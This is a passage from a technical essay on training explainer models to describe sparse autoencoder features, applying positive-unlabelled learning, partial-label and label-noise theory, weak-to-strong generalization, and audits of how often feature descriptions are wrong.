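When active sets differ in size, the rate also varies from one activation to the next. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) studies the weaker assumption that the rate may depend on the input in any way, but on nothing else. For instance, a patient with severe symptoms is more likely to see a doctor and get a diagnosis. A uniform draw from the active set fits this assumption because it gives each feature a rate of $1/|S|$, which is lower in crowded sets, and drawing by strength fits it too.

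If the rates are known, weighting can correct for them. A named example with rate $e$ stands for $1/e$ examples in which the feature is active, of which $1/e - 1$ went unnamed. Let $\ell_1$ be the loss of a prediction if the feature is active and $\ell_0$ its loss if the feature is inactive. Bekker and colleagues count a named example as active with weight $1/e$ and as inactive with the negative weight $1 - 1/e$, and count every unnamed example as inactive. For an active feature, the average over many draws is

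$$e\left[\frac{1}{e}\,\ell_1 + \Big(1-\frac{1}{e}\Big)\ell_0\right] + (1-e)\,\ell_0 = \ell_1$$

This is the loss that complete labels would have given. For inactive features the weighted loss is simply $\ell_0$, which is also correct.

The developer who makes the training pairs has the SAE and can read off each active set, so these weights are easy to compute. They are harder to compute for someone who receives only the finished pairs. Bekker and colleagues point out that if any example can have any selection rate, a missing label may equally well mean that selection was unlikely or that the property is absent. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) partly addresses this problem with a test of whether the rate is constant, but it also warns that modelling becomes impossible if selection depends on variables missing from the data. For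 the recipient of the pairs, the size of the active set may be such a variable.

### Features with a selection rate of zero

The correction multiplies by $e$ and divides by it again, so it needs $e$ to be above zero. Suppose the developer doesn't know the true rate and weights by a guess $\hat{e}$ instead. The average loss for an active feature becomes

$$\frac{e}{\hat{e}}\,\ell_1 + \Big(1 - \frac{e}{\hat{e}}\Big)\ell_0$$

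If $e = 0$, this equals $\ell_0$ for every guess. Training then treats the active feature as inactive, so the best prediction is that it never occurs. The explainer's mixture has the same flaw, since a feature the developer never draws adds nothing to it. Weights cannot correct this because they only change how much existing pairs count, and no pair exists for this feature.

A selection rate depends on several successive steps. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only positive results, so a diagnosis appears in the records only if the doctor tests the patient and stores the result. For an explainer, the SAE must have a feature for the concept, the feature must have a description, the description must pass any filter, and the draw must pick it. The selection rate is the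 product of the probabilities at each step, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

Features without a description are common in some dictionaries, because a labelling model needs passages that activate a feature to describe it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) sampled 2,000 random features of an SAE for Apertus-8B to get 250 that passed an activation threshold on its texts, which suggests that roughly one in eight did. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, 300 features were enough. A feature that does not activate on the labelling texts may still activate on others, such as texts in a language missing from the labelling collection, and it would then be active but have no description.

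Filters remove many more features. Karvonen and colleagues kept only features that scored at least 80% on their automatic test, which left about 15,000 of the 65,000 in each layer's SAE. If a developer used that list for one-of-many sampling, the other 50,000 features in each SAE would have a selection rate of zero. If the listed features were active as often as the others, about 18 of the 80 in an average active set could still be selected. The lowest achievable loss would fall from $\log 80 \approx 4.38$ to $\log 18 \approx 2.89$, so the explainer would appear to have improved even though its training labels no longer covered about three-quarters of the features.

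The features that a filter removes aren't a random sample, either. In the second stage of Meng and colleagues' filter, a description has to match at least seven of eight passages, so features that respond to several unrelated patterns will rarely pass. Filtering may still be worthwhile, since it also removes wrong descriptions. In the "hearing" example, a good filter would drop "names of months", and the explainer would no longer learn to write it, but it would never learn to write "newspaper prose" either.

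The third source of zeros is information the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose the activation at "hearing" encodes that the word is the object of "postponed", but the dictionary has no feature for grammatical objects. Then the active set has no entry to show that a description is missing. The developer can count undescribed or filtered features by comparing the active set with the list of descriptions. Here, the size of the error $h - \hat{h}$ indicates how much is missing but not what the missing information means.

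These zeros have different effects in the two training schemes. With single-direction pairs, a filtered feature's direction never occurs as an input, so no target contradicts its true description, and the explainer may extrapolate from similar directions. With one-of-many sampling, activations that contain the feature do occur, but their targets always name something else. The loss therefore pushes the probability of the feature's description towards zero on activations where it would be true. A language model may still generalise beyond its targets despite this pressure, and experiments that deliberately leave concepts unnamed can measure this. The explainer can also still learn to name the concept if the dictionary has a second feature for it whose description passed the filter.

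More data will help when the rate is small but above zero. *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption* (2022) assumes that every selection rate is at least a minimum $e_m$ and derives an error bound with terms that grow as $1/e_m$ and $1/\sqrt{e_m}$. When $e_m$ is 1/80, these factors are 80 and about 9.

In practice, a feature with a small chance of being named may never be named. If we drew one feature uniformly from each of one million activations, an average feature in a 65,000-feature dictionary would be named about 15 times. A feature that is active a tenth as often would be named 1.5 times on average, and about a fifth of such features would never be named.

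### Which direction a description belongs to

Partial-label theory becomes relevant when the unknown is instead which description belongs to each direction. When the target at "hearing" is "delays and postponements", the explainer receives the whole sum $h$, and nothing marks $v_C$ as the part that the target describes. Each direction in the sum has one true description, and the candidates are the descriptions of the whole active set. This has the same structure as matching faces to the names in a caption, except that the explainer receives the descriptions one at a time over many draws.

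Different contexts can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the descriptions that accompany $v_A$ at "hearing" include "court hearings and trials" and "places and locations", while elsewhere they include "court hearings and trials" and descriptions of contracts and sums of money. Only "court hearings and trials" is common to both. Cour and colleagues applied this idea to the television series *Lost*, where the screenplay lists who is in a scene but not which face is whose. Over 16 episodes, their method misnamed 6% of faces when it had to distinguish 8 characters, and 13% when it had to distinguish 32.

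It fails if two features are always active together. Let F respond to judges and verdicts and G to formal legal wording, with descriptions that match. Suppose that in the training text neither is ever active without the other, that no other feature is active, and that the developer draws evenly between the two. Three explainers could then learn the following:

| Learned meaning of the directions | Output for $v_F + v_G$ | Training loss | Output for $v_F$ alone |
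|---|---|---|---|
| each has its own description | half and half | 0.69 | "judges and verdicts" |
| the two descriptions are swapped | half and half | 0.69 | "formal legal wording" |
| each has both descriptions equally | half and half | 0.69 | half and half |

All three give the correct mixture on every training activation and reach the lowest possible loss, $\log 2$. The training pairs therefore provide no basis for choosing between them, and adding more of the same kind would not help. The text explainer's pretraining might favour the right answer, especially if the explainer started as a copy of the model under study and already uses these directions.

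The confusion does no harm on ordinary activations, because any explainer that training might produce gives the right output for them. It matters when a user supplies $v_F$ by itself, removes $v_G$ from an activation to see what changes, or runs the model on new text where one feature occurs without the other. Single-direction training doesn't have this problem, because each training pair matches a description to one direction.

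Drawing the target by strength can also resolve this ambiguity. The activation $3v_F + v_G$ then gets "judges and verdicts" as its target three times in four, while $v_F + 3v_G$ gets it one time in four. An explainer with the right assignment can reach a loss of 0.56 on these activations, while one that swaps the two descriptions gets 1.11. An even draw would produce each description half the time for both activations, so the difference in strength would not help identify the right assignment. Drawing by strength would not help either if F and G always had the same ratio of strengths.

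Cour and colleagues measure this kind of difficulty by the ambiguity degree. For an input $x$ with true label $y$ and a set $Z$ of extra candidate labels, it is

$$\varepsilon = \sup_{x,\,y,\,z} P(z \in Z \mid x, y)$$

where the supremum runs over all inputs and labels that can occur. In words, it is the highest probability with which any particular wrong label accompanies a true one. It is 0 for ordinary labelled data and 1 in the example of F and G. They prove that a classifier's true error is at most $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ times the rate at which it picks a label outside the candidate set, which is the only kind of error the data reveal. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$ the factor is 10, and at 1 the bound is infinite.

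The main obstacle is that particular features regularly occur together, which raises $\varepsilon$. Large active sets matter less, because if 79 extra descriptions came evenly from a dictionary of 65,000, $\varepsilon$ would be only 0.0012. Cour and colleagues prove a separate bound for each label, so an inseparable pair doesn't make other features harder to learn.

Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, prove that an ambiguity degree below 1 is enough for learning, provided that the class of possible classifiers isn't too complex and contains a perfect one. Their learner picks a classifier whose predictions fall outside the candidate sets as rarely as possible. If a wrong classifier's predictions never fall outside them, the learner may pick it, as with the swapped explainer above.

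They also consider groups of examples that share one set of labels, which is closer to an activation with its active set. In this case they require that, for any two labels $a$ and $b$, some groups contain $a$ without $b$ and others contain $b$ without $a$. They also assume that an example's label alone determines how the example varies. This fits SAE features reasonably well, since a feature has the same direction wherever it occurs.

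A developer can check the condition by running the SAE on the training text and seeing which features occur without each other. They can't check it directly from a finished dataset with one description per activation, because a single description doesn't show which features occur together. Cole and colleagues note the same problem for images with single labels.

The condition is stricter than necessary for an explainer. Suppose a feature for court hearings is never active without a broader feature for legal matters, but the broader one often appears alone. Liu and Dietterich's learner could label both directions "legal matters", and its answer would always be in the candidate set. An explainer trained on one-of-many targets would have a higher loss if it did the same. "Court hearings" appears among its targets only when the narrower feature is active, so if its output is a sum of each direction's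 contribution, that description has to come from the narrower feature's direction.

In a realistic dataset, two features that almost always occur together are almost as hard to learn to tell apart as two that always do. With 80 of 65,000 features active per token, an average feature is active in about 1,230 of a million activations. If it appears without its partner 1% of the time, it does so in only about 12 activations. At a selection rate of 1/80, an expected 0.15 of the targets for those 12 activations would name it. The pair is learnable in theory, but this dataset would probably contain no direct evidence of which description belongs to which direction.

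### How the candidate sets arise

Some partial-label methods come with a stronger guarantee, that they reach the best classifier with unlimited data, but they need an assumption about how the candidate sets arise. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) assumes that, given the true label $y$, every candidate set $s$ that contains it is equally likely, whatever the input. With $K$ labels,

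$$p(s \mid x, y) = \frac{1}{2^{K-1}-1} \quad \text{if } y \in s$$

and zero otherwise (the set of all labels doesn't count). This would fit a system that proposes random sets of labels and asks a person whether the right one is among them. Each wrong label then gets into the set about half the time, so a dictionary with 65,000 descriptions would give sets of about 32,500. Active sets have about 80 members, and legal features bring other legal features with them.

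In *Leveraged Weighted Loss for Partial Label Learning*, Wen, Cui and colleagues (2021) give each wrong label its own probability of entering the set, so "cat" can accompany "dog" more often than "truck" does. This corrects the problem with the size of the sets. But the labels still enter independently, whereas a passage about a trial activates a group of features at once.

A much weaker condition comes from Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*. They call partial labels proper if

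$$p(s \mid x, y) = C(x, s) \quad \text{whenever } y \in s$$

and zero otherwise. The function $C$ can depend on the input and the set in any way, but not on which member of the set is the true label. Wu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a simple rule for dividing belief among the candidates: each gets its ordinary probability given $x$, rescaled so that the candidates add up to 1.

This rule can fail when one feature implies a broader one. Suppose a learner considers a direction equally likely to mean "court hearings" or "legal matters", and sees it in an active set with exactly these two descriptions. If the broader feature is always active when the narrower one is, but the narrower is active only 20% of the time when the broader one is, this set is five times as likely when the direction means "court hearings". The correct probability of that meaning is therefore 5/6. The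 rule for proper labels gives 1/2 because it does not account for how likely each meaning makes the set.

Even where the rule holds, it doesn't solve the problem of F and G. It requires the probability of each description given the direction, and Wu and colleagues approximate that probability with the model's current output. If the model starts out assigning equal probability to the two descriptions, each gets a weight of one half, and training on those weights keeps the probabilities equal.

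Candidate sets also arise earlier, when the labelling model writes a description. For example, feature D's top passages fitted both "newspaper prose" and "names of months". These labels are probably not proper either. News reports often carry dates, so a newspaper feature could easily produce passages with both properties, while a feature for months would also pick up diaries, contracts and recipes. The fact that the passages share both properties is therefore evidence for "newspaper prose", and a method that assumes proper labels would ignore it.

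The usual labelling procedure keeps one description per feature and doesn't record the set of candidates. *SAGE* (2025) instead has a language model propose several explanations for a feature and test them on new text, partly because a feature may respond to several distinct patterns. Such a feature has more than one true description, whereas partial-label theory assumes there is only one.

All these methods also require the true label to be among the candidates. At "hearing", the candidate descriptions for $v_D$ are "court hearings and trials", "places and locations", "delays and postponements" and "names of months". None of them is right, but a partial-label method would still assign one of them to $v_D$.

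## Theory: when wrong descriptions average out and when they are learned

Partial-label methods fail when no candidate description is right, as with feature D. But classifiers often learn well from data with many wrong labels if the errors are spread across different labels and the right label is still the most common. The theory of label noise describes when this happens. It usually assumes one right label per input, so it applies most directly to explainers trained on single feature directions.

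### Noise models and the transition matrix

Let $Y$ be the description that fits a feature and $\tilde{Y}$ the one that the labelling model wrote. If there are $K$ possible descriptions, the transition matrix $T$ has $K$ rows and $K$ columns, with entries

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{Y} = j \mid Y = i)$$

Row $i$ gives the probabilities of what the labelling model writes when description $i$ would be right, and the diagonal entry is its chance of getting that description right. Here is an invented example with three descriptions:

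| Right description | Writes "French cities" | Writes "places and locations" | Writes "court hearings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "French cities" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "places and locations" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "court hearings" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the simplest model, symmetric noise, every right label has the same error rate and all $K-1$ wrong labels are equally likely. Class-conditional noise allows any entries in $T$, but the same $T$ applies to all inputs. For example, the noise is class-conditional if the labelling model writes "places and locations" for 60% of French-city features regardless of what else distinguishes them. With input-dependent noise, each input $x$ has its own matrix $T(x)$. For instance, the labelling model might make more errors on features whose strongest passages are in a rare language.

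If $\eta(x)$ lists the probabilities of the right labels for $x$, the probabilities of the written labels are

$$\tilde{\eta}(x) = T(x)^{\top}\eta(x)$$

Cross-entropy training fits the noisy label distribution $\tilde{\eta}$, so an explainer that samples its outputs will repeat errors about as often as they occur in its labels. The claim in the literature that noise does not change the best prediction means only that the most probable written label is still correct, which helps an explainer that decodes greedily.

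### When the best prediction survives

Under symmetric noise, where all wrong descriptions are equally likely, the correct one of $K$ possible descriptions remains the best prediction until the share of wrong labels reaches $(K-1)/K$. With ten descriptions, if the labelling model writes the right one only 20% of the time, it is still more common than any of the nine wrong ones, which appear about 9% of the time each. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Label Noise* on images of the ten digits. Their network's accuracy stayed close to the best possible until about 90% of the labels were wrong, then collapsed.

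Class-conditional noise can change the best prediction more easily. Zhu and colleagues prove that if every input has one certain right label, the best prediction stays the same exactly when each diagonal entry of $T$ is the largest in its row. The row for "French cities" doesn't meet this condition, because its diagonal entry is 0.4 and another entry is 0.6. If some inputs are ambiguous, large diagonal entries aren't enough. The only noise that preserves the best prediction for every possible dataset spreads its errors evenly over the wrong labels, though its rate may vary from input to input.

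A case with two labels shows why. Suppose the labelling model writes "places and locations" for 40% of French-city features and never makes the opposite mistake. If a direction has a 70% chance of being a French-city feature, the chance that its label says so is $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, and the best guess at the label becomes "places and locations". Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that such noise only moves the threshold. Let $\rho_+$ be the probability that a positive example gets a negative label and $\rho_-$ the probability of the reverse, with a sum below 1. The right rule is then to predict the positive label whenever its probability in the noisy data exceeds

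$$\frac{1 - \rho_+ + \rho_-}{2}$$

which is 0.3 in this case. Missing labels are the special case $\rho_- = 0$, where the formula gives half the selection rate, the same threshold as for positive and unlabelled data.

Rankings need no such adjustment. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) studied the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Class-conditional noise moves this probability towards one half by the same proportion for every model, so the model that ranks best on noisy labels also ranks best on clean labels.

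Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that, with two labels, input-dependent noise does not change the best prediction if the flip rate at each input is the same in both directions and below one half. The excess error on clean labels is at most $1/(1-2\rho_{\max})$ times the excess error on noisy ones, where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate. This factor is 5 when $\rho_{\max}$ is 0.4 and 50 when it is 0.49.

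Zhu and colleagues extend the analysis to many labels with a quantity called relative signal strength. It compares the top label's lead in the noisy data with its lead in the clean data, and it is zero wherever the two have different top labels. If the strength is too low on a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, no learning method can guarantee an excess error below $\frac{K-1}{K}\varepsilon$ without further assumptions, where $K$ is the number of labels, even with unlimited data. Training on the noisy labels as if they were clean comes close to this limit.

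### When noisy labels reveal the transition matrix

Several corrections to the training loss need $T$, but a developer who has only noisy labels may be unable to estimate it. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that different pairs of $T$ and $\eta$ can produce the same noisy probabilities, so no method can estimate both without further assumptions. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example with two labels. Suppose an input gets the positive label 70% of the time. The input could be positive with certainty and mislabelled 30% of the time, or it could be positive with probability 0.7 and mislabelled 10% of the time when it is positive and 23.3% when it isn't. Collecting more labels one at a time would confirm the 70% figure but not show which explanation is right.

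A common solution is to find anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. The frequencies of the written labels at an anchor point are a row of $T$. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single point with a group. For each class, the method selects the inputs that most reliably carry that class's noisy label and counts which labels occur among them. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, but a bias remains if the group includes inputs from other classes. The method suits datasets with many inputs per class. If nearly every feature in a dictionary has its own correct description, there is only about one feature from which to estimate each row of $T$.

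Liu and colleagues prove that when $T$ varies from input to input, three labels per input are necessary and sufficient to identify it. The labels must be informative and identically distributed, and their errors must be independent given the right label. If each input has only one label, the labels of its two nearest neighbours can serve as the other two, provided that all three inputs share the same right label and the same $T$. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) gets the extra evidence from the noisy labels of other, correlated classes. Recent work still needs some structure of this kind. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) lists arbitrary input-dependent corruption among the cases its method doesn't cover.

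Free text makes the problem worse because there are so many possible labels. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a transition matrix over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens would have roughly 10 billion entries. The paper restricts the matrix to its diagonal, which in effect assumes that all wrong tokens are equally likely. For descriptions, this assumption would rule out a preference for "places and locations". *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers the matrix unsuitable for language models trained on open-ended answers, because wrong answers form an open set without clear classes.

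### One description, many copies

In the model of Natarajan and colleagues, each training example has an independent chance of a wrong label. But the labelling model writes one description per feature, and the developer reuses feature D's description every time D comes up in training.

Repeating one description across targets limits what more data can do. Suppose the labelling model is right 60% of the time, and one-of-many sampling names a certain feature in 15 training targets. If the labelling model wrote a new description for each target, with independent errors, there would be a 79% chance that most of the 15 were right. With 150 targets, the chance would rise to over 99%. But if all the targets repeat one description, the chance stays at 60% for any number of targets.

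The explainer still learns from further activations, because they show the feature in new contexts. For D, it learns to write "names of months" more reliably. At "hearing", that phrase gets D's whole quarter of the mixture, and "newspaper prose" gets nothing.

In the noise models' terms, this is input-dependent noise with an error rate of either 0 or 1. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study labels that one model produces to train another, and doubt that noise models suit such labels at all, because the errors are not random. If we apply the models anyway, every wrongly described feature has an error rate above one half and a relative signal strength of zero, so $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong descriptions. If 30% of the descriptions are wrong, the guaranteed error is also about 30%, unless we can assume something about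 how features relate to each other.

The number of independent errors therefore can't exceed the number of described features. If a developer drew a million targets from the roughly 45,000 descriptions that Karvonen and colleagues kept, each description would appear about 22 times on average, but the dataset would contain at most about 45,000 independent errors. The copies don't help to identify $T$ either, because Liu and colleagues require three labels, and 22 copies of one description count as only one.

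### Five neighbouring features

Repetition can't average out the error in a feature's label, so any averaging has to come from other features. Suppose five features have similar directions and the same correct description, and the labelling model describes each separately. If the explainer treats the five directions alike, it is effectively trained on five labels for one input. It learns to give each wording a probability equal to its share of the five labels, and greedy decoding picks the most common one.

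If each description is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the probability that at least three of the five are right is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,5-j} \approx 0.68$$

The explainer would then be right 68% of the time, although only 60% of its labels are right. This gain depends on greedy decoding. If the explainer sampled its outputs instead, it would be right only as often as its labels.

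A right description needs three votes only if the wrong ones all have the same wording. If they all differ, two votes are enough. This gives the following probabilities that the right description is the most common:

| Each description is right | Wrong descriptions all differ | Wrong descriptions all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 91% | 68% |
| 40% of the time | 66% | 32% |

When labels are right 40% of the time, the explainer is more accurate than the labels if their errors scatter and less accurate if their errors agree. A larger group widens the gap. With 15 neighbours and errors that agree, the majority is right 79% of the time if the labels are 60% accurate, but only 21% of the time if they are 40% accurate. The rule about the rows of $T$ describes the limit of a very large group, where the explainer gives the right description if it is more common than any single wrong one.

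The calculation gives each feature one vote, as in training on single directions. One-of-many sampling gives more votes to features that are active more often. If one of the five is active ten times as often as each of the others, it supplies 10 of every 14 targets. Its description then always wins, and the explainer is right 60% of the time, the same as with that feature alone.

The vote can also introduce errors when the neighbours' correct descriptions differ slightly, because averaging recovers only what they have in common. Suppose one feature responds to appeals and its four neighbours respond to criminal trials. Even if all five descriptions are right, an explainer that treats the directions alike will label the appeals feature "criminal trials".

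### Errors that agree

Whether errors scatter or agree depends on how the labelling model makes them. One likely habit is to name the broad topic of the passages instead of the more specific property that activates the feature. A feature's strongest passages may all mention French cities, but they also all mention places, so "places and locations" is a safe answer for an unsure labelling model. (It counts as an error here because a more specific description was available.)

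Labels that are wrong because they are too broad are especially likely to match each other. Five specific mistakes about a French-city feature, such as "train stations", "football clubs" or "wine regions", would probably produce five different phrases. Labels that name only the broad topic repeat the same phrase each time, not only for French cities but also for ports and river valleys.

Neighbouring features also give the labelling model similar evidence, because features with close directions tend to fire on many of the same passages. When those passages share a misleading property, such as the dates in D's news reports, a model that mislabels one feature will probably mislabel the other in the same way. If the five descriptions were always either all right or all wrong, a vote among them would be right exactly as often as a single description.

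Partial dependence already removes most of the benefit. If the errors of $n$ descriptions have a correlation of $r$ with each other, the share that is right varies as much as it would among

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent descriptions. With $r = 0.5$, five neighbours are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of neighbours is worth more than two.

A second labelling model would help only if it made different mistakes. Liu and colleagues warn that artificially generated labels are likely to become dependent on each other, because similarly trained models resemble each other. Giving two labelling models the same passages and instructions would make them even more likely to agree.

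### What a flexible explainer can memorise

So far the explainer has treated neighbouring directions alike, but a flexible enough explainer can learn that one of the five directions goes with "train stations" and the other four with "French cities". Learning this lowers its training loss and preserves the error. More training on the same pairs makes this more likely.

Zhu and colleagues compared flexible and constrained models on photographs of ten kinds of objects, labelled by human annotators. A whole network trained on the noisy labels overfitted, and its accuracy fell as the noise increased. They then froze a network that had learned from images without labels and trained only a linear classifier on its output. With about 40% of the training labels wrong, the classifier correctly labelled 95.7% of test images. They estimate that the most probable noisy label was wrong for at most 4% of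 the images, so most of the annotators' errors were scattered. But the dataset has thousands of separately labelled images per class, whereas a dictionary may have only a handful of features for a concept.

Explainers also differ in how much they can memorise. The simplest useful adapter of Pepper and colleagues uses one scale and one bias vector for all inputs, so it cannot store a separate error for each feature. Their largest adapter did memorise training pairs. Memorised errors do the most damage when a user asks about a feature from the training dictionary, because the explainer returns the faulty description it learned.

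Constraining a model can also make it less accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear classifier on raw pixels was robust to noise but inaccurate at every noise level, because it couldn't represent the differences between the classes. Similarly, an explainer with too little capacity would give the same description to features that need different ones.

Limited capacity also does not protect against the labelling model's systematic errors. "Use the broad topic" is a simple rule that lowers the loss on thousands of features at once, so even a small adapter could learn it. For example, the adapter's bias vector could push all outputs towards broad topics. The explainer would then make this error even on directions that the labelling model never described, whereas it can repeat a memorised error only where it recognises the feature.

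The effect of wrong labels can also change during training. Yang and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. Early in training, the model's accuracy against the true answers improved about equally on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems. Later, its accuracy on the incorrectly labelled ones fell behind. They attribute the early gains to shared parameters, which let what the model learns from correct answers carry over to similar problems whose reference answers are wrong.

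An explainer could show the same pattern, in which case stopping training early would avoid some memorisation. But Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which reinforces a wrong answer only if the model produces it. Cross-entropy training raises the probability of every wrong description in the dataset, including those the explainer would never have written on its own. Stopping early is also unlikely to prevent a habit found in the descriptions of thousands of features, since the explainer learns it from the start.

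### When a student does better than its teacher

The five-neighbour example is a small case of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a less reliable teacher and ends up more accurate than the teacher. Lang and colleagues give conditions under which this must happen. Their theory suits feature descriptions because it treats the teacher's errors as fixed, so a repeated input always gets the same label, right or wrong.

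In this theory, neighbours are inputs that should have the same label, such as paraphrases of a text. For an explainer, they could be similar directions with the same correct description. The student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all its neighbours the same label. The other requirement is expansion, which means that correctly labelled inputs have enough wrongly labelled neighbours. For any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled inputs on which the student is correct and robust, if the group makes up a share $p$ of all correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must include at least a share $cp$ of all wrongly labelled inputs. A high $c$ means that the errors are scattered among correct labels.

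A robust student then can't copy the errors without also getting their rightly labelled neighbours wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate among inputs with a given right label, $u$ the share of those inputs on which the student isn't robust, and $d$ the share on which it disagrees with the teacher. If $\alpha$ is below one half and $u$ and $d$ are small enough, Lang and colleagues prove that the student's true error is at most

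$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,u \;+\; d \;+\; \alpha\left(1 - \frac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Without expansion, $c$ is zero and the bound is never below $\alpha$, so it can't show any improvement on the teacher. Once $c$ exceeds 2/3, the last term is negative.

They tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. These are the results on the reviews that the rule did label, with the student's worst figures from five training runs and a tighter version of the bound:

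| True class | Measured $c$ | Rule's error | Student's disagreement with the rule | Bound on the student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but none overall on positive ones, where the rule was less accurate and its errors were less scattered. Correction also depends on the student's representation. As Lang and colleagues point out, a student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproducing the rule perfectly and correcting none of its errors. An explainer that starts as a copy of the model under study may already have a useful representation, since it processes similar directions in similar ways.

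The theory also covers inputs without any label. On reviews that the rule had skipped, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% of random guessing. This suggests that explainers trained on single directions can extrapolate to a filtered feature only if its neighbours kept their descriptions and most of those descriptions are right.

The theorem's conditions distinguish isolated wrong descriptions from systematic ones. If the labelling model makes scattered mistakes on one feature in five, most wrongly described features have correctly described neighbours, and a robust explainer can correct the wrong descriptions. If the model writes "places and locations" for 60% of French-city features, $\alpha$ is above one half for that description and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any gain if all the features for one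 rare language have wrong descriptions, because their neighbours' descriptions are wrong too and $c$ is close to zero.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the same theory to argue for lowering the teacher's error rate while keeping the training data similar in distribution to the original. Filtering feature descriptions lowers the error rate but also changes the distribution. If a filter removes the descriptions of all of a feature's neighbours, the explainer has no nearby examples to learn from when it describes that feature.

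An explainer that scores higher than its labels may still have learned the labelling model's systematic errors. Suppose features come in groups of five. In half the groups, descriptions are right 60% of the time and the wrong ones all differ. In the other half, descriptions are right 40% of the time and the wrong ones all agree. Greedy decoding would raise overall accuracy from 50% to 62% but lower accuracy on the second half from 40% to 32%.

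## Audits of feature descriptions: how often they are wrong, partial or shared

Whether an explainer ends up better or worse than its labels depends on how many descriptions are wrong and whether they are wrong in the same way. Researchers have measured how many are wrong, both by hand and with automatic scores, but have barely measured whether the errors are shared.

Meng and colleagues checked Neuronpedia's descriptions by hand before using any as training data. They took 200 random features from a 262,000-feature SAE built for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model.

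| Finding | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top passages show no coherent pattern | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate description | 23 | 11.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate description | 22 | 11% |

Only 11.5% of the features passed both tests. Allowing for sampling error, the true share for this SAE is probably between 8% and 17%. About half of the 45 coherent features had correct descriptions, with a range of 37% to 65%. That range is too wide to tell whether most descriptions of coherent features are right. This matters because, when errors agree, a vote among neighbours helps only if most of the descriptions are right.

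The sample covers one layer of one SAE, and another inspector might disagree about which features show a coherent pattern. Karvonen and colleagues' filter, a different test on smaller SAEs, passed about 23% of features. Meng and colleagues also noticed that well-described features were concentrated among the low-numbered ones, which this SAE's training method favours, so a noise model with the same error rate for all features doesn't fit.

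### What automatic scores can miss

Nobody can read a whole dictionary of this size by hand, so larger audits use a language model. The main scoring methods give it different tasks:

| Method | The language model's task | Errors that can still get a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predict the feature's activation at every token | too broad |
| Detection | pick out the passages that activate the feature | too broad, or equally true of similar features |
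| Fuzzing | pick out the passages with the right tokens marked | right tokens, wrong context |
| Generation | write new passages that should activate the feature | too narrow, or one meaning out of several |
| Intervention | match the description to text written while the feature is amplified | wrong about what activates the feature |

Simulation is the oldest of these. Its score is the correlation between the activations predicted from a description and the real ones, usually on a mix of the strongest passages and random ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" still scores highly, because it covers all the passages where the feature fires and the test contains few other uses of the word.

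Detection was meant to fix this by including passages that don't activate the feature, but random passages are a weak test. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) scores each description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains "stop", and the feature fires on a tenth of those and on no other passages. If the 100 non-activating passages are random, there is a 91% chance that none contains "stop". In that case, the description "the word stop" classifies all 200 passages correctly, although nine out of ten passages that fit it don't activate the feature. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* therefore tests descriptions on non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones.

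Generation can show that the description "stop" is too broad, because a model asked for sentences with "stop" may well write about a bus stop, which doesn't activate the feature. But it would not show that "stop after don't" is too narrow, since every sentence written from that description activates the feature and "can't stop" is never tested. When EleutherAI tried the method on 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, a significant fraction failed to produce any activating text. Some of these failures may be due to the model that wrote the sentences rather than the descriptions.

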